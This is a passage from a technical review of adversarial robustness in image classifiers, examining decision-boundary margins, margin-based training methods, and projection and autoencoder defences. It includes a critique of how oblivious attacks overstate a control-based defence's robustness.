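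For real images, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues split the input space by spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse patterns that vary slowly across the picture to fine ones that change from pixel to pixel. In networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet, the margins were small for coarse patterns and large for fine ones. When they swapped the coarse and fine patterns in every image and trained new networks, the margins largely swapped too, so the difference comes mainly from the data, not the architecture. On CIFAR-10, the margins were similar at all frequencies.

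The MNIST and ImageNet results count against the idea that boundaries are closest where data vary least. Most of the variance in natural images is in the coarse patterns, and the measured margins were smallest in those directions. Projecting such images onto their coarse patterns would keep the directions in which the boundary is close, so it should enlarge the margin very little.

In a more direct test, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the finer patterns from CIFAR-10 images, keeping a 16 × 16 block of frequencies in each colour. This projects the images orthogonally onto a flat subspace with 768 of the 3,072 dimensions, so the formula for a random linear classifier, √(d/r), predicts that the margin will double. But a network trained on the original images classified only 27% of the filtered ones correctly. Placing this projection in front of an already trained network would therefore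 make it misclassify most images. After a few more epochs of training on filtered images, the same network reached 91%, which shows that the filtered images still contain nearly all the information needed to classify them.

The retrained network's margins along the removed frequencies were now large, without any projection at test time. A network trained on filtered images from the start behaved the same way. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that networks create boundaries only along features that help separate the training data, and lose those boundaries when the features disappear. But networks don't use every such feature. A network trained on MNIST images without their coarse patterns still classified 98.7% of test images correctly, so the fine patterns carry plenty of information that ordinary MNIST networks make little use of.

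### Changes kept on or off an estimated manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, give nearly the opposite account. They propose that training first pulls the decision boundary very close to the whole data manifold, then presses shallow dimples into it so that each training image is on the correct side. A steep slope perpendicular to the manifold lets the network fit the labels with shallow dimples, which are easier to learn than deep ones. It also means a tiny step off the manifold changes the label. They show both phases in small fully connected networks, with data on a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three.

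The experiments on image networks used autoencoders to estimate the manifold. Each number in an image's code was varied slightly to see how the rebuilt image changed. These changes span a flat surface that approximates the manifold around the image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) was then run three times: without restriction, with every step projected onto this surface, and with every step projected perpendicular to it. On CIFAR-10, the average distance to a label change was 0.30 without restriction and 1.87 on the surface.

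The table below gives the distances for all three data sets relative to the unrestricted attack. It also gives the length of an unrestricted adversarial change divided by the length of its on-manifold part, and the same ratio for a random direction.

| Data set | Dimensions of the surface | Length divided by on-manifold part, random direction | Length divided by on-manifold part, adversarial change | Distance on the surface | Distance perpendicular to it |
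|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 times | 1.03 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 times | 1.01 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 times | 1.02 times |

The distances seem to strongly support projection. If the data manifold were this flat surface and E projected exactly onto it, the projected margin would equal the on-surface distance, which is four to six times the original margin.

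The CIFAR-10 network is the only one whose adversarial changes point further off the data manifold than random directions do, and the difference is small. Its adversarial changes make an angle of about 80 degrees with the manifold, compared with 78 degrees for a random direction. On ImageNet and especially MNIST, adversarial changes are closer to the manifold than random directions are. The networks' sensitivity is off-manifold mainly because over 95% of all directions are.

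The distances are also close to what the linear formula gives. If the boundary near an image is flat, restricting an attack to a subspace multiplies the distance by the length of the unrestricted change divided by the length of its part inside the subspace. The predicted factors are 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5, and the measured ones are 3.6, 6.2 and 5.7. For perpendicular attacks, the predicted factors are 1.04, 1.02 and 1.02, which are also close to the measured ones. Shamir and colleagues also report that the on-manifold part of an adversarial change causes only 8%, 4% and 2% of the whole change's effect on the scores. A flat boundary would give 7%, 3% and 3%, so this adds little to the evidence from the angles. All of these results are compatible with dimples, but they can be explained without them.

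The CIFAR-10 distances are also rough. According to the paper, the attack took steps of length 0.12 without restriction and 1.2 on the surface. An attack that takes steps of 1.2 and stops at the first label change could overstate a distance of 1.87 by more than half, so the true factor might be well below six.

In the tests by Stutz and colleagues, the distance back to the manifold nearly equalled the length of the change, but here too a random change would give a similar result. In 784 dimensions, a random change to a handwritten character would end up 97% of its length away from the subspace through the 50 nearest neighbours. For the computer-generated letters, where only six numbers could vary once font and class were fixed, the figure would be over 99%. The measurements are correct, but they can't show that attacks leave the manifold more than random changes do.

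Stutz and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for such a preference. If a well-trained network's error is nearly constant along the manifold, the direction in which the error grows fastest must be perpendicular to the manifold. In the extreme case, adversarial changes would have no component along the manifold. Shamir and colleagues' measurements are far from this extreme, at least for the surfaces their autoencoders produced.

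Stutz and colleagues trained the same networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As test error fell, attacks confined to the manifold succeeded less often, while the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. More data thus seems to enlarge the on-manifold margin, which is the upper limit on what projection can achieve, but not the network's own margin. Projection should therefore be able to enlarge the margin more for accurate networks than for inaccurate ones. The relationship between test error and on-manifold attacks was clear for the letters and handwritten characters but weaker for pictures of clothing, where the generative models approximated the manifold less exactly.

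### Empty directions and directions with little variation

The two explanations of small margins make opposite predictions for directions in which the training data don't vary. Shamir and colleagues expect the boundary to be close in those directions, because nothing stops the network from using them, while Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues expect it to be far away, because those directions contain no features.

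The accounts of Shamir and colleagues and of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues both have experimental support, but from different networks. Shamir and colleagues' toy networks are fully connected, and each first-layer neuron keeps part of its random starting weights in empty directions. Small convolutional filters have no such frozen weights. The filtered CIFAR-10 images also have empty directions, and the convolutional network trained on them ended up with large margins there. In the finest group of frequencies, 95% of test images had a margin above 5, partly because the group is small and even a randomly oriented boundary is far away within a few dimensions. For the image models that people use, I find Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' account more convincing.

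Shamir and colleagues' image measurements don't contradict it, because their 128-dimensional surfaces leave out much of the real variation between photographs, including fine detail that helps a network tell the classes apart. Small margins in the directions off these surfaces may reflect features that the network has learned to use. In that case, an embedding that removes those directions will enlarge the margin but also remove information that the network relies on, as happened with the filtered images.

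### How the answer depends on the estimated manifold

Shamir and colleagues chose the dimensions of their surfaces rather than estimating them. Their ImageNet surface, for photographs of goldfish and white sharks, has 3,584 dimensions. Other work suggests much lower numbers. Salvatore and colleagues estimated about 20 for a single CIFAR-10 class, which may be too low, and Haldar and colleagues estimated about 30 for photographs of dogs and churches.

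The factor for a random direction in CIFAR-10 rises from 4.9 to 12.4 with 20 dimensions instead of 128. The ImageNet factor rises from 6.5 to about 70 with 31 dimensions instead of 3,584. We could therefore report almost any degree of "off-manifold" by choosing the dimension. The comparison with a random direction is more informative, but it could also change with a better estimate. If a network's sensitivity were concentrated in the 20 most important dimensions, the gain from projecting onto them would be far smaller than 12.4.

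The location of the surface is even less certain than its dimension. Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 autoencoder moves a clean image by 7.88 on average, more than half of a typical image's distance from the average image. A plain projection onto 216 principal components moves it by only about 3. The paper also gives a mean squared error of 0.0001 for the autoencoder, which would mean a distance of just 0.55 if it is an average over all pixel values. The two autoencoder figures disagree, but both are larger than the 0.30 that an unrestricted attack needed to change the label. Shamir and colleagues avoided this error by moving the surface to pass through the clean image. A deployed embedding can't do the same because it receives only the attacked image.

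## Margins in the network's own features

Margins are easier to compute in the last hidden layer than in input space, where finding the shortest change that flips a label takes a long search for every image and estimating the data manifold adds errors. The final classifier is linear in the last hidden layer's values, called features, so the margin there has an exact formula. A large feature margin doesn't guarantee a large input margin, but in most adversarially trained networks, images with large logit margins tend to have large input margins. Training for large feature margins is a less reliable way to get large input margins, and the robustness of the most robust networks comes more from adversarial training on huge amounts of data than from any margin objective.

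### From features to pixels

Let Φ(x) be the features of image x, and let w_i be the final layer's weight vector for class i. If class i has the highest score, the feature margin is the smallest value, over all rival classes j, of

(F_i(x) − F_j(x)) / ‖w_i − w_j‖.

This is the multi-class formula for linear classifiers, applied to Φ(x) instead of x. Dividing it by K, the Lipschitz constant of Φ, gives a lower bound on the input margin.

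Suppose the feature margin is 3 and K, the most that the network stretches distances anywhere in the input space, is 6. The input margin is then guaranteed to be at least 3/6 = 0.5. If training doubles the feature margin to 6 but triples K to 18, the guarantee falls to 0.33. The true input margin may have grown or shrunk, because the bound is often loose. The network may stretch distances by less than K near a given image, and the nearest boundary point in feature space may not be the features of any image.

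Feature margins are also easy to inflate without moving the decision boundary between images. Multiplying all features by ten and dividing the final weights by ten makes both the feature margin and K ten times larger but leaves every score unchanged.

Feature margins on clean images can't show a benefit from projection. If the embedding E leaves a clean image unchanged, F and F∘E compute the same features and scores for it, so their feature and logit margins are equal. Projection can enlarge the input margin only by making the features less sensitive to changes in the image.

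### Training for large feature margins

Wu and Yu add two terms to the usual training loss. One rewards a larger feature margin, up to a cap, and the other pushes each layer's weight matrix towards orthogonality, which keeps K small. They compare this loss with ordinary training and with the orthogonality term alone, using a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ℓ2 size 0.2 | Accuracy at ℓ2 size 0.4 | Estimated average margin |
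|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.8% | 39.8% | 36.3% | 0.09 |
| Orthogonality term only | 80.5% | 58.7% | 32.5% | 0.26 |
| Both terms | 78.1% | 59.8% | 38.7% | 0.31 |

Most of the increase in the estimated margin comes from limiting the stretch. The robust accuracies are harder to trust because the attack, PGD, probably got stuck on many images. The ordinary network loses only 3.5 percentage points of accuracy when the attack doubles in size, whereas Paiton and colleagues' standard network fell to 1.9% accuracy at an attack size of 0.25.

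A method that widens score gaps can make PGD fail without moving the decision boundary. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and that gradient is proportional to the total probability the network gives to wrong classes. If the top class scores 20 higher than a single rival, this probability is about two in a billion, and rounding errors can distort the gradient or erase it.

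Zhong and Deng (2019), in *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization*, enlarge distances between features more directly. (The "embedding" in their title means the features.) They scale each feature vector to length 1, which rules out inflation by rescaling. Each training step takes a source image s and a target image t from another class, then finds a small change δ that moves the features of s towards those of t. Writing φ for the scaled features, they add the penalty

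max(0, m + ‖φ(s + δ) − φ(s)‖² − ‖φ(s + δ) − φ(t)‖²).

The penalty is zero when the attacked image's squared distance to the target exceeds its squared distance to the original by at least m. Because the penalty uses attacked images, it also discourages the network from amplifying small changes near the training data.

Zhong and Deng tested a ResNet-18 on MNIST with three attacks of ℓ∞ size 0.3. One takes a single large step, another takes many small steps, and the third takes small steps towards the class with the lowest predicted probability.

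| Training | Clean accuracy | Single step | Many steps | Many steps, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 6.0% |
| Adversarial, with single-step attacks | 99.6% | 99.9% | 3.1% | 47.2% |
| Triplet penalty | 99.5% | 96.8% | 98.7% | 95.1% |

The excellent result in the last row may be unreliable, because the single-step attack did more damage than the many-step attack under the same size limit. A many-step attack that works properly should do at least as much damage as a single step. This one also took only about 80 steps of 1/255, barely enough to reach the limit of 76/255 in a straight line.

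The triplet-trained ResNet-18 was about 97% accurate on adversarial examples computed on other networks, which is mildly reassuring. But Zhong and Deng did not use gradient-free attacks, measure input margins, or test on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Their adversarial training baseline was also weak because it used only single-step attacks.

As m increased from 0.2 to 1.4, a small network, LeNet-5, became steadily more robust, while the ResNet-18's robustness did not change. The ResNet-18's accuracy under attack was already near its maximum, so it might not have reflected a real difference in margins.

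The other tests used face recognition, where an attacker alters a stranger's photograph until its features resemble those of a chosen person. For networks trained on the VGGFace2 data set, an attack of about a dozen steps within an ℓ∞ limit of 10/255 always succeeded against the original network. The success rate fell to 63.8% after fine-tuning on adversarial examples and to 35.6% after fine-tuning with the triplet penalty. On MS1M, which contains many more people, the success rates for the two methods were nearly equal, at 62.6% and 61.4%.

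### Margin consistency

Logit margins might show which images are closest to the boundary, even though they don't give the input margin in pixels. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a network margin-consistent if, for any two images, the one with the larger input margin also has the larger logit margin. They prove that this holds exactly when, for every attack size ε, some logit-margin threshold perfectly separates vulnerable images from robust ones.

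Real networks satisfy the definition only approximately. Ngnawé and colleagues measured how closely they satisfy it using Kendall's τ, which is the share of image pairs that both margins rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.75 means that the rankings agree on 87.5% of pairs. They estimated input margins with FAB, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

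| Robustly trained networks | Number | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, apart from the next two | 17 | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, DyART | 1 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, MMA | 1 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 13 | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 10 | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 5 | 0.63 to 0.78 |

The two exceptions come from training methods designed to enlarge input margins, described below. It's unclear why they differ, especially since an MMA network trained for the ℓ2 norm reached 0.66. Using the exact feature margin instead of the logit margin hardly helped. A small additional network, trained on the features of 5,000 images to predict input margins, raised τ to 0.62 for DyART and 0.57 for MMA. The two networks' features evidently contain information about the input margin that the score gap doesn't capture.

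Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that consistency arises when Φ stretches distances towards the boundary by roughly the same factor for every image. A small Lipschitz constant isn't enough, because it limits the largest stretch but allows the stretch to vary below that limit.

The factor differs greatly between networks. To catch 95% of the images vulnerable at 8/255, the logit-margin threshold had to be 1.2 in one CIFAR-10 network and 11.0 in another. A logit margin of 5 would suggest that an image is robust in the first network but may be vulnerable in the second, so the method can rank images within one network but can't compare networks. The method still saves computation. By attacking 500 images to find the threshold, Ngnawé and colleagues could estimate robust accuracy on all 10,000 test images quite accurately for the consistent networks.

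These results may not hold for F∘E. Projection leaves the logit margins of clean images on the manifold unchanged, so the ranking holds only if projection enlarges the input margins in a way that mostly preserves their order.

### Training for large input margins

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues proposed a large-margin loss that penalises input margins estimated to be below a chosen minimum. It estimates each margin as DeepFool's first step does, by dividing the score gap by its slope. Differentiating the slope would take a lot of computation, so the training step treats it as a constant. The step therefore widens the score gap without accounting for any increase in slope, the same weakness as in the numerical example above.

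Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, search for the boundary instead. MMA stands for max-margin adversarial training, and its objective is to minimise

Σ max(0, d_max − margin(x)) over correctly classified images + β Σ loss(x) over misclassified images,

where d_max is a cap beyond which a larger margin earns no further reward and β sets the balance between the two parts. The margin is itself the result of a search, so the training procedure works indirectly:

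1. Classify a batch of training images and set the misclassified ones aside for ordinary training.
2. For each correctly classified image, run PGD to find a promising direction, then search along that direction for the point where the label changes.
3. If that point is closer than d_max, add it to the batch with the image's true label.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss on the misclassified images, the boundary points and, with half the weight of the boundary points, the clean versions of the correctly classified images.

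At the boundary point, the true class and a rival class have equal scores. Raising the true class's score there puts the point on the correct side and moves the boundary away from the image. Ding and colleagues prove that a suitable small step increases the margin if the search has found the nearest boundary point.

Adversarial training at a fixed ε instead reduces the largest loss within distance ε of every image. If an image's margin is 0.01 and ε is 0.031, the attack finds a point well beyond the boundary. Reducing the loss at that point doesn't necessarily move the nearest part of the boundary away from the image, and may even bring it closer. Ding and colleagues show that each training step raises a lower bound on the margin when ε is smaller than the margin, but only an upper bound when ε is larger.

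One test tracked the ℓ2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. After training at a fixed ε of 2.5, 37.8% of the margins were below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with a cap of 3. In the ℓ∞ norm, training at a fixed ε of 24/255 failed, with 10.9% accuracy on clean images. Raising ε gradually to the same value gave 58.4% accuracy, as the theory would suggest.

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, examined how a single step of adversarial training changes each margin. If a step raises the true class's lead at the nearest boundary point by 0.1, and this lead changes by 5 per unit of distance, the boundary moves about 0.02 away from the image. They found that the boundary moved closer to about 29% of the images with margins below 8/255, even though those images were in the training batch.

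Xu and colleagues' method, DyART (dynamics-aware robust training), finds a nearby boundary point for each image and follows the gradient of the margin, including the slope that Elsayed and colleagues treat as constant in their step. It minimises e^(−αR)/α for every margin R below a cutoff, so smaller margins get more weight. In one comparison, the boundary moved closer to 15.3% of the most vulnerable images with DyART, compared with 29.2% without it. The preference for small margins is quite mild, however, since with Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 settings (α = 3 and a cutoff of 16/255), the weight falls only from 1 at zero margin to 0.83 at the cutoff.

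The comparison uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Two are improved versions of PGD, one searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and one uses the network's scores but no gradients. All networks in the table are WideResNet-28-10s. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training with separate terms for accuracy and robustness.

| Training | Clean accuracy | 2/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
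|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.7% | 79.1% | 53.2% | 16.1% |
| TRADES | 82.9% | 77.7% | 54.3% | 21.6% |
| MMA | 83.2% | 74.2% | 44.0% | 13.8% |
| DyART | 85.6% | 79.2% | 54.7% | 20.8% |

MMA does worse than ordinary adversarial training at every perturbation size. DyART is best at 8/255, but by less than half a percentage point. In Ding and colleagues' own tests, which used PGD and attacks transferred from other networks, MMA was slightly ahead of ordinary adversarial training at 8/255, with 47.2% against 46.5%.

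In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) added parts of DyART to the large-margin loss one at a time. They trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with perturbations of up to 8/255, using AutoAttack and APGD-CE, the AutoAttack component that maximizes the cross-entropy loss. "Burn-in" is an initial period of ordinary training, and λ is the weight of the margin loss.

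| Training | Clean accuracy | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Large-margin loss | 87.4% | 14.3% | 0% |
| With burn-in | 86.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential loss, λ = 25 | 85.2% | 26.8% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential loss, λ = 1,000 | 83.6% | 49.3% | 0.13% |
| With margins measured by FAB | 85.2% | 5.4% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.8% | 33.5% | 33.2% |

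The fall from 49.3% to 0.13% shows how misleading a single attack can be. The simple loss probably widened the score gaps until cross-entropy gave APGD-CE little gradient to use, a problem that did not affect the other attacks in AutoAttack. Zhong and Deng's triplet-trained networks were not tested against attacks like these, so their 95% could conceivably fall sharply too.

Brooks and colleagues attribute DyART's success to its more accurate gradient of the margin, which seems right. Measuring the margin more accurately, with FAB, did not help. They also credit the exponential loss, but its slope is nearly constant if α is 3, and the loss brought no improvement at λ = 25. The larger λ probably explains most of the improvement under APGD-CE.

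### The smallest margin and the average margin

A method can enlarge the smallest margin in a data set while reducing most of the others. Suppose that 99 of every 100 points in one class lie at (5, 0) and the remaining one lies at (1, 3), and that the second class is the mirror image through the origin. A linear classifier with weights (1, 0) gives these points margins of 5 and 1, for an average of 4.96. The hard-margin SVM, with weights proportional to (0.6, 0.8), gives every point a margin of 3, which triples the smallest margin but cuts the average by 40%.

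Wu and Yu found the same pattern when they trained a linear classifier to separate the 0s and 1s of MNIST. The smallest margin rose towards that of the SVM, as theory predicts for gradient descent, while the average margin fell. The average kept falling after the classifier had labelled every training image correctly. Small neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 behaved similarly, though Wu and Yu only estimated these margins, using randomly sampled slopes. They note that the conflict between the smallest and average margins disappears for highly symmetric data sets.

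Whether projection enlarges the margin also depends on whether the margin is the smallest or the average. In the earlier example of two concentric circles, projection raised the smallest margin, which Chen and colleagues use, from 0.01 to 0.15. With equally many points on each circle, the average stayed at 0.15. Robust accuracy at a given ε need not follow either quantity.

### The standard that an embedding has to beat

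*Auto-ART* (2026) lists a 2023 network by Wang and colleagues as the state of the art on CIFAR-10, with 70.69% robust accuracy at 8/255. Newer networks may do better, so this is the minimum for an embedding to beat. For ImageNet, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports 60.1% at 4/255 for a ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network.

| Data set and attack limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
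|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 95.2% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |

All three networks use adversarial training. The ConvNeXt-L trained for 300 epochs with strong data augmentation (random alterations to the training images). The first CIFAR-10 network trained on 50 million additional images generated by a diffusion model. Generated images also raised DyART's robust accuracy by 9.2 points, from 54.7% to 63.9%, whereas its advantage over ordinary adversarial training was 1.5 points. With the same architecture and generated images, Wang and colleagues' adversarial training reached 67.3%, though the amounts of generated data may have differed. A good model of the data manifold can evidently enlarge margins during training, without any embedding when the classifier is in use.

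Existing estimates don't settle whether exact projection in front of an ordinary network could match the 83.7% at ℓ2 size 0.5. The projected margin can't exceed the on-manifold margin, and estimates of that margin disagree. Fawzi and colleagues searched on generated CIFAR-10 images and found it to be below about 0.2 for a quarter of them, which would rule out a match. Shamir and colleagues found an average of 1.87 on their autoencoder's surfaces, which is well above 0.5 and would make a match possible.

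## Attacks on classifiers protected by projections and autoencoders

Attacking a network with its embedding in place directly tests whether projection enlarges the margin. The outcome depends mostly on whether the attack takes the embedding into account. The closed-loop control system of Chen and colleagues raises an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy from 0% to almost 64% under attacks that ignore the embedding. The same group found gains of less than one percentage point under attacks that account for it, though on networks that were already robust. Two defences from 2017 allow a more direct measurement of the margin. They lengthened the shortest label-changing perturbations that attackers could find by 6% to 67%, whereas Proposition 1 suggests lengthening by a factor of 3.8 for a random linear classifier on CIFAR-10.

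### Corrections at every layer

The closed-loop system corrects the values inside the network as well as the image. Let x₀ be the image, x_t the values after t layers, and F_t the layer that comes next. The system adds a correction u_t before each layer, so that

x_{t+1} = F_t(x_t + u_t),

and chooses all the corrections together to minimise the sum over layers of

½‖E_t(x_t + u_t) − (x_t + u_t)‖² + (c/2)‖u_t‖².

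As before, E_t is the embedding for layer t, and c sets the penalty on large corrections. A textbook control problem would also include a term that penalizes missing the final target, here the correct label. Chen and colleagues leave that term out because the system has no access to the correct label.

A correction at one layer changes the values in every later layer, so the system can't choose the corrections separately. It runs the network forward, works backward to find how each correction affects the distances in later layers, adjusts the corrections and repeats. The 2022 version starts from u_t = E_t(x_t) − x_t, which moves each layer's values to the output of its embedding. It then does three rounds with ten adjustments per layer.

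If the system corrects only the image and c = 0, the best correction is E(x) − x, so the network receives E(x) and the whole system is F∘E. The margin analysis covers only this case. With corrections in hidden layers, the system is still a single classifier with a decision boundary, so its margin is defined the same way. But the theorems about hidden layers limit how far a change can spread through the network, and they don't give a distance to the boundary.

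### Results of oblivious attacks

In their main tests, Chen and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the bare network F and then gave the attacked images to the controlled system. For the embeddings, they used either autoencoders, with a larger convolutional network for the image itself, or orthogonal projections onto principal components, as in the linear theory. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an attack limit of 8/255.

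| Network and images | No embeddings | Autoencoders | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.71% | 92.81% | 87.04% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0% | 63.89% | 59.98% |
| WideResNet-28-8, clean | 95.41% | 92.63% | 87.72% |
| WideResNet-28-8, attacked | 0% | 75.39% | 68.11% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18, clean | 82.39% | 87.51% | 81.00% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18, attacked | 48.72% | 66.61% | 53.06% |

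Chen and colleagues summarise the principal-component results as accuracies above 60% under ℓ∞ attacks and above 80% under ℓ2 attacks. In their table, however, the five ordinary networks range from 50.1% to 68.1% under ℓ∞ attacks, and none exceeds 78% under ℓ2 attacks.

The gains on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, were smaller. Three adversarially trained networks rose from about 25% to between 30% and 31% at the same limit. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes, an ordinary EfficientNet-b0 rose from 0.2% to 46.1% at 4/255.

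In the CIFAR-10 table, the adversarially trained ResNet-18's clean accuracy is 5.12 percentage points higher with the autoencoders than without them. A projection that leaves clean images in place can't change clean accuracy, so the autoencoders must have moved at least 5% of the test images far enough to correct the classifier's predictions. This can happen because Chen and colleagues trained the autoencoders both to reproduce clean data and to reduce the classifier's error on the reconstructions. The autoencoders therefore work partly as extra layers of the classifier, which may account for some of the measured robustness.

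### Why these accuracies do not measure the projected margin

These attacks searched for the boundary of F, so their failures give no bound on the projected margin. Such attacks can overestimate that margin even when projection works perfectly. In the earlier linear example, with weights (1, 3), the point (2, 0) and data on the first axis, projection raises the margin from 0.63 to 2. An oblivious attacker moves along (−1, −3). Projection discards the second coordinate, so the label changes only when the first reaches zero. That takes the change (−2, −6), whose length is 6.3, more than three times the projected margin.

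The same calculation works for any linear classifier. Let s be the size of the score, and let projection multiply the margin by k = ‖w‖/‖Pw‖. A change of length t straight along w, towards the boundary, reduces the projected score by t‖Pw‖²/‖w‖. The label changes when

t = s‖w‖/‖Pw‖² = k² · s/‖w‖.

The oblivious attack therefore needs a perturbation k² times as long as before, although the margin has grown only k times. If projection multiplied a CIFAR-10 classifier's margin by 3.8, an oblivious test would give a factor of about 14.

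For deep networks, the result also depends on how far past F's boundary the attack goes. A change that barely flips F's label is easy to undo, because almost any shift back towards the original image may be enough. The 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues shows this effect with three oblivious attacks on a ResNet-20 with principal-component embeddings, which classified 88% of clean images correctly.

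| Attack on the bare network | Accuracy at 2/255 | At 4/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | 56% | 40% | 20% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 50% | 31% | 11% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 75% | 75% | 76% |

PGD keeps increasing the network's error until its last step. The Carlini–Wagner attack usually stops once the label has changed, so a larger perturbation limit makes no difference to it. Both attacks reduced the unprotected network's accuracy to 0% at 8/255, but the protected network's accuracy was 11% under PGD and 76% under Carlini–Wagner. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore at most 11%.

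AutoAttack, which the 2022 paper used, also does not strengthen a misclassification after achieving it, as Croce and colleagues point out. This may be why principal components appear to give 60% at 8/255 in the 2022 paper and 11% in the 2021 one, although the networks differ too. By default, AutoAttack also returns the original image when the attack fails or the network had already misclassified that image. If Chen and colleagues kept this default, two thirds of the "attacked" test images in the row for the adversarially trained ResNet-18 were unaltered.

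A successful oblivious attack gives an upper bound on the system's margin. The 2021 paper reports one against a simpler system that projects each layer's values separately instead of choosing the corrections jointly. Under the same oblivious PGD, this system kept 4% accuracy at 2/255 and 0% at the larger limits. It is much closer to the projection in the margin analysis, and it gave almost no protection even against an attacker who ignored it. The full system's additional 46 points at 2/255 come from the joint optimization, for which there is no margin theory.

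Chen and colleagues also report that the full system beat projecting the input alone by 43, 35 and 25 points under PGD at the three limits. These leads can't be for the ResNet-20 in the table, because its accuracy was only 31% at 4/255 and 11% at 8/255. Whichever network they used, the attack was again oblivious.

### The same group's adaptive test

An appendix to the 2022 paper describes an attack with full access to both the network and the control method. Chen and colleagues ran it on three adversarially trained networks, with AutoAttack limited to perturbations of 8/255.

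| Adversarially trained network | Without control | With control | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 48.72% | 48.77% | 0.05 |
| ResNet-34 | 49.31% | 49.96% | 0.65 |
| ResNet-50 | 48.68% | 48.98% | 0.30 |

Chen and colleagues describe the average improvement as 0.5 to 1 percentage points, but the gains in their table range from 0.05 to 0.65 and average 0.33. The smallest gain, for ResNet-18, amounts to five of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. The same three networks had gained 16 to 18 points in the oblivious tests.

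Even the small gains may not come from projection. For this test, Chen and colleagues trained new autoencoders on attacked images to restore the clean values and make the classifier correct under attack, which is adversarial training applied to the embedding. A few extra adversarially trained layers might improve robust accuracy slightly without bringing images any closer to a data manifold.

These autoencoders had only two layers, and Chen and colleagues expect more powerful ones to do better. That's possible, but the paper has no adaptive test of the embeddings that produced the large gains against oblivious attacks, or of an ordinary network. The ordinary network would have been the more interesting case, because its margin is so small that projection could help far more.

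### The independent test of the 2021 system

In 2021, Chen and colleagues argued that an adaptive attack on their system would be extremely difficult. They reasoned that the attacker would have to find a change that leaves no reconstruction error in any layer, so that the system makes no corrections. Croce and colleagues reply that an attack only has to cause a wrong label, because the system can detect a change, correct for it and still misclassify the image.

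Since the published accuracy at 8/255 was just 11%, Croce and colleagues tested the system at 2/255, where it had looked best. They ran the official code with principal-component embeddings. No trained network was available, so they trained a ResNet-20 and searched for some undocumented settings. Their copy classified 89.1% of clean images correctly.

The adaptive attack lets the system compute its corrections for the current image, then holds them constant while computing the gradient of the final pass through the network. This gradient is approximate because it ignores how the corrections change with the image, but it worked well.

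| Attack at 2/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bare network | 0% |
| Controlled system, oblivious PGD | 34.5% |
| Controlled system, adaptive PGD | 9.5% |
| Controlled system, stronger adaptive PGD | 5.6% |

Croce and colleagues' copy reached 34.5% under the oblivious attack, where the original paper had reported 50%, so they may have attacked a somewhat weaker system. They also tested only a small network with linear embeddings, using the 2021 version of the system, which lacked the autoencoders of the 2022 paper. Still, the fall from 34.5% to 9.5% is convincing evidence that oblivious testing overstated this system's robustness, because the network, the embeddings and the 20 attack steps were the same in both cases and only the slope the attack followed differed.

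The 5.6% accuracy is weaker evidence about the margin. It means that at most 5.6% of the test images have an ℓ∞ margin above 2/255, or 0.0078, but the margins could still have grown. Nearly half of the images in Paiton and colleagues' tests lay within about 0.0023 of a standard network's boundary in the ℓ∞ norm. Tripling a margin of 0.0023 would give 0.0069, which is still below 2/255, so accuracy at that limit would not show the increase.

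The protection also slows classification: in Croce and colleagues' test, the system took 59 times as long as the bare network to classify an image. In *PID Control-Based Self-Healing to Improve the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this overhead impractical for large models. They replace the repeated optimization with a formula that holds if the layers are linear and preserve lengths. With c = 0, the formula reduces to an orthogonal projection at each layer, much like the simpler system that kept 4% accuracy in the 2021 tests on images.

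### An unmoved boundary with a better score

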